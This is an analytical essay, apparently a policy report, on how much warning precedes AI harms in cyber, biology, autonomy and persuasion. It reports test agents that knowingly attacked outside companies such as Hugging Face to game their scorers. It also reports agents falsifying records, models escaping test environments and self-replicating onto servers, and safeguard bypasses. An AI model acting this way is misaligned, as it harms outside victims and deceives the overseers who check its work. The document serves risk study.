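The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asks in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) whether the leading developers have all crossed the same capability threshold. The known intrusions started between April and July, which fits that idea. But Irregular was involved in the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, which offers a simpler explanation for some of the clustering. The disclosures also came close together partly because one company's announcement led others to check their records.

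### Faulty tests or reckless agents

Anthropic at first considered its three incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. Its prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. A model that believes every computer it can reach is part of the exercise is not disobeying anyone when it attacks one. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She is more worried about people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm.

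The design of the tests clearly contributed to the unauthorised actions. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. OpenAI also found afterwards that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

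The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not mistaken it for a simulation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, mostly to help the other agents find out how the test was scored so that they could all trick the scoring program.

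The agents started looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible, but that doesn't excuse what they did next. Some tasks in ordinary work can't be finished as specified either, and an employer would want an agent to report that. In AISI's tests, badly written prompts made some tasks look impossible, but agents also took unauthorised actions when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

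Anthropic has since moved away from its first position and now identifies two alignment problems in the incidents: "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The company considers these cases more serious than those it had described before. In all four runs that hit one of the victims, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the victim was a real company and carried on.

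Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the behaviour is hard to train away because it has appeared at several developers despite their strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's NCSC, objects to lumping the cases together because different things went wrong in each. He thinks the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

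Martin is right that the cases differ. Configuration errors may explain most of what happened at Meta, but they explain much less of what happened at OpenAI. Better-sealed tests would have prevented most of the damage in all these cases, but they would not have changed how the models respond to an obstacle. The cases are therefore still a warning about persistence, even if the testers were at fault.

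The evidence for deception is more mixed. AISI's agents lied to real people to get their code accepted. At OpenAI, at least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% did so in small trials. Wherever METR could see a motive, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and there was no sign of a plan to mislead human staff. METR had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read most of the records, and could not rule out that these copies gave a misleading picture. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

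Some evidence suggests that newer models behave better. The newest of the three Claude models in Anthropic's July report, an internal research model, stopped by itself when it concluded its target was real. By then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company. Anthropic is cautious because three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. Google reports that Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases. However, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which a Claude model kept going until it had used up its computing budget. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, still tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not finish the task any other way.

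### One event in two domains

The cyber interval for misuse began with the extortion campaign of August 2025. The interval for autonomous operation began 11 months later, when the Hugging Face incident became public. That incident was also the first clear public warning of cyber attacks by agents that no human attacker had directed. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

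One event could open both intervals because the agents' hacking skill made their misbehaviour consequential. Models have found ways to cheat on their tasks for at least a decade. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards alone, and METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests. These cases interested specialists but did not make the news because there was no outside victim. An agent just as willing to cheat but worse at hacking would have remained inside OpenAI's test, and its attempt might simply have been added to a list like METR's.

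This makes the warning about misaligned agents much shorter than the one about criminals. It lasted about two months, from the Hugging Face disclosure to OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra (the rough end point used earlier), compared with 13 months for criminals. Agents were willing to break rules before then, but few people outside the field had reason to notice until the agents had also become skilled enough.

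Some misbehaviour needs no hacking skill. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). If a case like that had become public first, it could have started the autonomy interval without providing any evidence about cyber offence. Instead, the Hugging Face incident is evidence for both domains, and an analyst who counts it once for each will overestimate how much warning there has been.

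### How far the agents were from being uncontainable

OpenAI could still end the activity by stopping the tests. Responders began stopping them on 19 July, hours after the alert, and by 20 July nobody at the company could start that test again. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the main model. The agents had run programs on other companies' machines, but the models behind them depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, so they could not have kept themselves going after a shutdown.

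Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out of its test environment in the three incidents the company reported in July. Mythos 5 also had trouble getting resources. At one point it tried several ways to raise money for a phone number, and all failed.

METR had reached a similar conclusion before these incidents came to light. In February and March 2026, it assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against people actively trying to shut them down.

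Measures short of halting every run worked poorly at OpenAI. The agents were back on the internet within two days of the early July repairs. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Containment therefore depended on OpenAI being able to halt every run and on its staff deciding to do so, which they had declined to do on 27 June.

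Mills reported that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, most with no known harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face incident the most severe the company had seen. This pattern of many small failures and few serious ones fits Shah's expectation that lesser warnings would come before any attempted takeover. But although OpenAI's agents stated their intentions openly in their written reasoning, the company did not connect them with an attack on an outsider until 73 days after the first attempt. An AI that hid its aims, as Kokotajlo described, would not appear in the count of episodes.

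## Harms that arrive at a step and harms that grow by degrees

OpenAI's agents broke many small rules before they attacked another company. Whether other risks come with similar warning depends partly on how harm grows as AI improves. The threshold in a domain is graded if expected harm rises steadily with AI capability, so that slightly better AI does slightly more harm. It is sharp if expected harm stays almost flat as capability increases and then rises steeply.

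The shape of the curve also affects how people locate the closing threshold. On a sharp curve, the threshold lies near the point where the line rises steeply, and most observers would roughly agree on where it is. A graded curve has no such point, so somebody has to decide how much harm society can contain.

Harm can rise steeply when an attack works only if many steps succeed in a row, or when something that spreads by itself starts to spread faster than people remove it. Voting rules and single decision-makers can also turn a small change into a large one.

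### Ten steps in a row

If an attack has ten steps that must all work, and the attacker has an independent 70% chance of success at each, the whole attack succeeds 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. A 36% improvement at each step therefore makes the whole attack 21 times as likely to succeed. With ten separate small frauds, each of which pays off by itself, the same improvement would bring only 36% more successes.

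| Success at each step | Ten-step attack succeeds | Expected successes in ten separate frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 7 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 8 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 9 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 9.5 |

Success rates exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because getting from 90% to 95% may take a large improvement in the AI. Epoch AI's formula for test scores accounts for this. With the slope of 0.2 used earlier, capability has to rise by 23 points to take a one-step attack from a 1% chance of success to 50%. A ten-step attack with equally hard steps needs a rise of only about 10 points. If capability rose by one point a month, defenders who noticed the first rare successes would have 23 months before the one-step attack worked half the time, but only about 10 months for the ten-step attack.

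A single difficult step can keep an attack's overall success rate low. If nine steps each succeed 95% of the time and the tenth succeeds 20% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 13% of the time. An AI that improved only at the tenth step, raising it to 95%, would raise the overall rate to 60%.

Being able to retry helps an attacker a great deal. With three tries at each step, someone with a 70% chance per try completes all ten steps 76% of the time. Hackers can often try again within minutes, while a failed laboratory step can waste days. The steps may also depend on the same skill, so someone who manages the first will probably manage the rest. If each attacker succeeds at either all ten steps or none, the chain behaves like a single step.

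### Written answers and laboratory work

Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and AI has so far helped novices much more with the written steps than with those done by hand. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

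AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar gain in planning. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with a group using only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean a 54% success rate in the AI group.

The largest public trial of hands-on work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who judged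 the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). At growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

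Small gains at each step of a task multiply, which helps to reconcile these findings. If AI raised a novice's chance at each of ten steps from 60% to 70%, the chance of finishing would rise almost fivefold, from 0.6% to 2.8%. In two groups of this size, the expected number of finishers would be about 0.5 without AI and 2 with it, too small a difference to distinguish from luck. The trial's detailed records fit this explanation. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than of the other group had completed the step.

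Other reasons are more practical. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed the model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show techniques that are hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly describes skill, not knowledge, as often the main barrier for untrained people. Zhang and colleagues found that even on the written problems, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

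AISI's own laboratory studies suggest a larger benefit from AI. AISI reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between heavier use and success at growing cells. The published trial should count for more, because AISI's report gives no participant numbers or success rates for its studies. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were more persistent, rather than because the AI helped them.

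The trial was nevertheless too small to be conclusive. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. One of the investigators, writing for METR (2026), says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, but still wants AI companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, since good safeguards take months to develop. A steep curve is another reason to build them early, because by the time completion rates have clearly risen, the next small gain at each step could raise them much further.

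### From laboratory skill to epidemic risk

Some researchers have tried to estimate how such abilities would change the risk of an epidemic. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, carried out the largest survey of this kind for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters about the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers:

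| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The second and third figures fit together oddly, since passing a written test is a much smaller achievement than enabling half of all non-experts to build a virus. The experts may have taken the test as a sign of many other abilities, or the difference between the medians may mean little. Most of the experts expected AI to pass the test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on it by April 2025. On the experts' figures, that would have justified a fivefold increase in the estimated risk. The laboratory trial suggests that this increase was too large, at least for attacks by novices.

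The last figure shows that a steep chain can also help defenders. Screening DNA orders affects only one part of an attack, but if that part usually fails, skill at the other parts does not help the attacker much.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk from attackers working alone. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and to design worrying attack plans. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, an average of about 1.4 million per epidemic. Even at the higher risk, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, so the public could see nothing unusual after the risk had grown nearly sevenfold.

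### Many small break-ins and a few enormous ones

Break-ins also require a series of steps, and an experiment on hacking found a pattern much like the laboratory trial's. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave AI to half of 157 people who attempted simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technically trained people who finished by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first questions, and that help may have given them the basic skills and motivation to continue.

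AI working alone also had trouble with long chains. In 2025, AISI tested models on a simulated network with a series of nine goals. The models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three goals but seldom the other two. By late 2026, two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network. Because the networks differ, these results don't measure how much models improved, but they are in the direction we would expect from the ten-step calculation.

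In practice, many attackers try many targets, so total break-ins would rise fairly steadily as attackers improve, starting with the easy targets. Suppose three organisations take 3, 10 and 30 steps to break into. An attacker with a 70% chance of success at each step gets into the first 34% of the time, the second 2.8% of the time and the third about once in 44,000 attempts. At 95% per step, the success rates are 86%, 60% and 21%. But if the best-defended organisation holds most of the money or runs the power grid, most of the possible harm would come from breaking into that organisation, where the success rate rises sharply.

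Losses have a heavy tail when a few huge events make up much of the total. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion campaign had paid $500,000, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million. The Binance theft, in which AI played a small part, cost about 740 times as much. Small cyber crimes therefore give plenty of warning that attacks are becoming easier, but they are a poor basis for estimating the size of the worst one.

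Jackson and colleagues want thresholds for cyber risk to be numerical, with the uncertainty stated, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. They propose calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes and effects with a probability for each link. For phishing, the causes include how realistic the messages are, how well they fit the victim and how much of the work is automated. This approach suits graded harms because new evidence about any one cause changes the overall risk estimate. It is harder to apply to rare disasters because there are few past cases from which to estimate the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues note that Meta defines its cyber thresholds by outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, instead of by skills alone. Outcomes are a natural choice when no particular level of skill separates tolerable from intolerable harm.

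### When an agent can pay its own way

Autonomous operation has perhaps the sharpest threshold of the four domains. An escaped agent needs computers to run on, which it could rent or steal. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that an agent that funds itself needs enough expected revenue to cover computing, storage and payment fees, plus reserves for bad periods. An agent that earns slightly less than it spends stops when its money runs out, while one that earns slightly more can continue and save up for a second copy. An agent that steals computing time would have few bills but would risk losing its computers whenever their owners noticed.

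To spread, the agent must also copy itself faster than people remove the copies. Let R be the average number of working copies that one copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the last, and one escaped agent leads to an average of 1 / (1 − R) copies in total, counting itself. That is 10 copies at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. If R is 1.1, each generation is larger on average than the last, and the fiftieth alone would average about 117 copies.

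Even when R is above 1, most escapes might fail. In a standard model in which copies appear and disappear at random, the descendants of a single agent all die out with probability 1/R, or 91% at R = 1.1. At that R, ten independent escapes give a 61% chance that at least one line survives. Small outbreaks would therefore probably come first and tend to grow larger as R approached 1. People would get this warning only if agents tried to spread before they were likely to succeed. Kokotajlo's mutiny argument gives some reason to doubt that they would.

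AI models have improved rapidly at the separate skills needed for self-replication. AISI's RepliBench tests tasks such as obtaining money and computing power, passing identity checks and staying on a machine. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at the early stages than at copying themselves and staying on a machine. AISI argues that a model probably cannot replicate unless it can do all the component tasks, and that it may still fail even if it can.

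Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) later tested hacking and copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working AI model on it. The table leaves out attempts in which the agent refused.

| Model | Released | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
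| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Air and colleagues divided the task into eight milestones. If the milestones were equally hard and independent, Claude's success rate on each would have risen from 70% to 80% and then to 97%. A tester who counted only complete copies would have recorded success rates of zero, zero and then one in three for OpenAI's models.

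These agents installed a copy of an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. Some open-weight models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, each copy infected the next server until there were three new copies, in less than three hours. But R on the real internet depends on how fast people find and remove the copies, and nobody was defending these servers, so the experiment gives little information about it.

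*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, rating the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed conflict. It appeared in October but covers models only up to mid-2025, before the jump in the table.

The evidence that AI agents can earn money is weaker. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an AI runs a vending-machine business for a year. A strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and the top models listed there earned a small fraction of that. In a newer competitive version, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements with its rivals, according to Vending Times (2026). Neither simulation shows whether an agent could find real customers, and Mythos 5 could not raise the money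 for a phone number. Current agents might find it easier to steal money than to earn it, given what they have done for human criminals.

Developers have loosened their rules on self-replication. Air and colleagues report that in 2026 Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer delays releases because of it.

### One vote and one official

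The harm from persuasion appears to grow by degrees if it is measured by the number of people persuaded. A slightly more convincing AI changes slightly more minds, and no single change of mind makes much difference to society.

Elections can make the gradually growing harm from persuasion arrive at a step. If a candidate leads by 10,000 votes, an AI that persuades 5,000 of that candidate's supporters to switch to the opponent produces a tie, and one more switch changes the government. Persuading 4,000 would not have changed the result, and few people would have asked why the lead shrank. The step is sharp only when the contest is close, and a campaign cannot be sure beforehand how close it will be.

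A single gatekeeper can have the same effect. An AI that wants access to a laboratory or a payment system may need to convince only the one person who can grant it. If any of 100 employees could let it in, and it has a 1% chance with each, it succeeds 63% of the time. If three officials must all agree, persuasion becomes a chain like the others, and a 1% chance with each gives the AI a one-in-a-million chance of success. The maintainer who refused an agent's code during AISI's tests was a gatekeeper of this kind.

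### Harm without small warnings, and harm people get used to

Graded harms usually produce small cases before large ones. In cyber, the extortion and espionage campaigns happened long before anyone judged a model capable of catastrophe. A sharp harm may produce no small successes at all, so its warnings have to come from failed attempts or from tests of the separate steps. Outsiders may never see the failed attempts, and a laboratory test harms nobody, so it does not count as an opening event. The warning interval in biology could therefore be zero even if researchers had watched novices get further through the procedure each year.

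Whether a harm arrives at a step or grows by degrees also affects how much proof a regulator should ask for. Uuk and colleagues warn that risks of losing control may look less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is similar. They advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for both. That seems right for harms with sharp thresholds, though regulators would still find it hard to tell a danger that has not yet produced evidence from one that does not exist.

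Small warnings are useful only if people react to them, and slow growth can prevent that. A public that demanded action only when harm rose by at least 50% in a year would respond if harm from AI fraud doubled in a year, but would never respond if it grew by 40% a year, even though it would be more than five times as high after five years and 29 times as high after ten. The tens of thousands of episodes of misbehaviour by AI agents under investigation by September 2026 might have caused alarm if they had appeared all at once.

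People could also lose control of AI gradually. Uuk and colleagues describe a passive loss of control, in which competition and trust lead people to hand over important decisions until the systems become too complex for anyone to oversee. Their assessment excludes this possibility and focuses on AI that actively resists control. AISI reports that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes work such as transferring assets. Each new permission may be reasonable by itself, and there may be no attack or escape to mark the point at which people can no longer take the decisions back.

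Jackson and colleagues recommend setting a numerical limit in advance, which offers some protection because the limit does not rise as people get used to more harm. Such a limit is easier to set for fraud than for delegation, since there is no loss to count when an AI makes a decision well.

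## How defences move the threshold

How dangerous a model is depends partly on what it attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which has relatively strong security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. All three ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. An organisation as secure as Zero Energy might have kept out GPT-5.6 Sol but been breached by its successor, even with the same defences.

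Weaker networks reach that point sooner. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, poorly defended company. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed it once in ten attempts. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results apply only to networks that nobody is watching. Many real networks are unwatched, and their closing threshold is lower than a bank's.

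### A race between attack and defence

Suppose AI can now complete one-hour hacking tasks, and uncontainable harm requires 16-hour tasks. Capability is then four doublings short of the threshold. At AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the gap closes in about 19 months.

Now suppose defenders keep making attacks harder, so that the task length required also doubles, every 12 months. Each month AI gains 1/4.7 of a doubling and defenders take back 1/12. The time left is:

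Months until closing = G / (1/a − 1/d)

G is the gap, measured in doublings, a is the doubling time of attack capability, and d is the doubling time of defence. With these figures, the gap closes in about 31 months. If defence doubles as fast as attack, the denominator is zero and the gap never closes.

| Defence doubles every | Attack doubles every 4.7 months | Attack doubles every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|
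| Never | 19 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 31 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 87 months | 22 months |
| 4.7 months | Never closes | 30 months |

The right-hand column uses the faster pace implied by AISI's tests with a higher token limit. The same defensive effort, doubling every 12 months, gains 12 months against the slower attackers and less than four months against the faster ones.

If defenders double the required task length once and then stop, they gain just 4.7 months in the left-hand column. Only continued improvement can keep the gap open permanently. The model leaves out a good deal. Most importantly, nobody has measured defence in doublings, so the 12-month figure is an assumption.

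### Buffers, adaptation and scale

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that although each new leading model costs more to train than the last, the cost of matching a given level of performance falls steeply. A policy of permanently denying terrorists a dangerous level of ability would therefore require monitoring more and more people, and would work less and less well.

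Prices for running models fit this argument. AISI found that on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point at which such models are widely available. Unlike a warning interval, it can start with a test result or a clear forecast, before any misuse. The two ways to lengthen it are to delay the spread of the ability and to predict the ability earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai planned a short delay, holding back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of safety work while selected security partners used it. Two weeks is about a tenth of the doubling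 time at AISI's February pace.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability, taking as given that the capability exists and who has it. It divides adaptation by when it acts. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence prevents the initial harm from that use, and remedy limits the damage that follows. A company worried about phishing could hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train staff to spot false messages (defence), and put misleading documents on its servers in case a thief gets in (remedy). All three raise the closing threshold, although remedy doesn't prevent break-ins.

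Whether more AI on both sides helps the attacker or the defender may depend on how much they use. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing investment by both sides often favours attack at first and defence later. This could happen, for example, with a program that has 20 flaws, if attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which on average number 20 × p × (1 − p).

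| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 10.0 |

Better searching eventually helps the defender in the middle column, but not in the last one. A defender who finds nearly everything but repairs only half of it is worse off than when neither side could find much.

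In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict*, Andrew Lohn (2025) examined how AI would change nine published arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. Lohn concluded that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer about which side AI favours. Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar view by considering how defenders differ. Well-funded organisations may gain from AI, while those with old systems and few staff face stronger attackers and can make little use of the new tools.

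### Finding flaws and repairing them

Software has the fastest defences of the four domains. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the selected defenders who got Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Earlier, in July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers knew about, in time for it to be fixed, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

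The number of known flaws then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume.

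Repairs have lagged elsewhere. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher if maintainers have made repairs that the ledger does not yet show, but it would have to be much higher to resemble the middle column of the table above. Microsoft can repair its products with its own staff, while much of the world's shared software depends on a few volunteers.

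Defenders had about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with in 2026 as in 2025, although the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited barely changed. VulnCheck puts that share at about 1.4%, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. At 1.4%, that is about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

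Fixing a flaw can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish code fixes before the update reaches users, and each fix shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A company that finds flaws faster but ships updates at the old speed gives attackers more fixes to exploit before users are protected.

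So far the damage has been smaller than some people predicted. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits warnings that a model like Mythos would be a disaster in criminal hands. Lambert wrote it after a wave of critical disclosures known as "Black October". A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had been released openly in April. He largely stood by this, with some nervousness, and pointed out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit must still get people to visit the right website.

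Lambert may be right, but the bearable outcome in autumn is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos to repair flaws for more than four months. If that buffer worked, the result would look much like what Lambert saw.

### How long the buffer lasts

In mid-2026, AISI found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cyber, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from June, had similar cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months that matches the lower end of AISI's range. It judged the same model's overall ability to be level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. As AISI warns, the lag in cyber is no guide to the lag in biology.

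Later figures do not show the gap narrowing further. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch AI's cyber index to match GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August would put those models in January or February, before Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic treat GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos at building complete exploits, which would make the lag four to five months. Both results can hold if GLM-5.3 is better at exploits than at the other skills in the index. Tests by the security firm Irregular suggest that GLM-5.3 still has trouble with long attacks. It completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), though no other open model had done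 better.

GLM-5.3 came with safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison. But anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, so the exact percentage matters little for the length of the buffer.

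Four to seven months is enough time to install updates and change passwords, but not to replace a power grid's control systems or train a new generation of security staff. Repairing 10,000 flaws in that time would take 47 to 82 repairs a day. In the race model, the lag moves the date for attackers who need an open model from month 19 to between months 23 and 26. This delay occurs only once, because open models then improve at the same pace as closed ones unless the gap changes.

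### Vaccines, stockpiles and DNA orders

Biological defences are much slower to build than software repairs. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days for new diseases. Even in that time, unchecked infections that doubled every ten days would grow about a thousandfold. Vaccines also take longer to deliver, because each dose has to be made, transported and injected, while a software repair can reach millions of computers within days.

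Defences that exist before the release are therefore far more useful. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines or antivirals that work against many pathogens. Stockpiled vaccines protect only against expected diseases. They would help more against a novice copying a known virus than against an expert using AI to design a new one, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology. Masks and clean air do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance.

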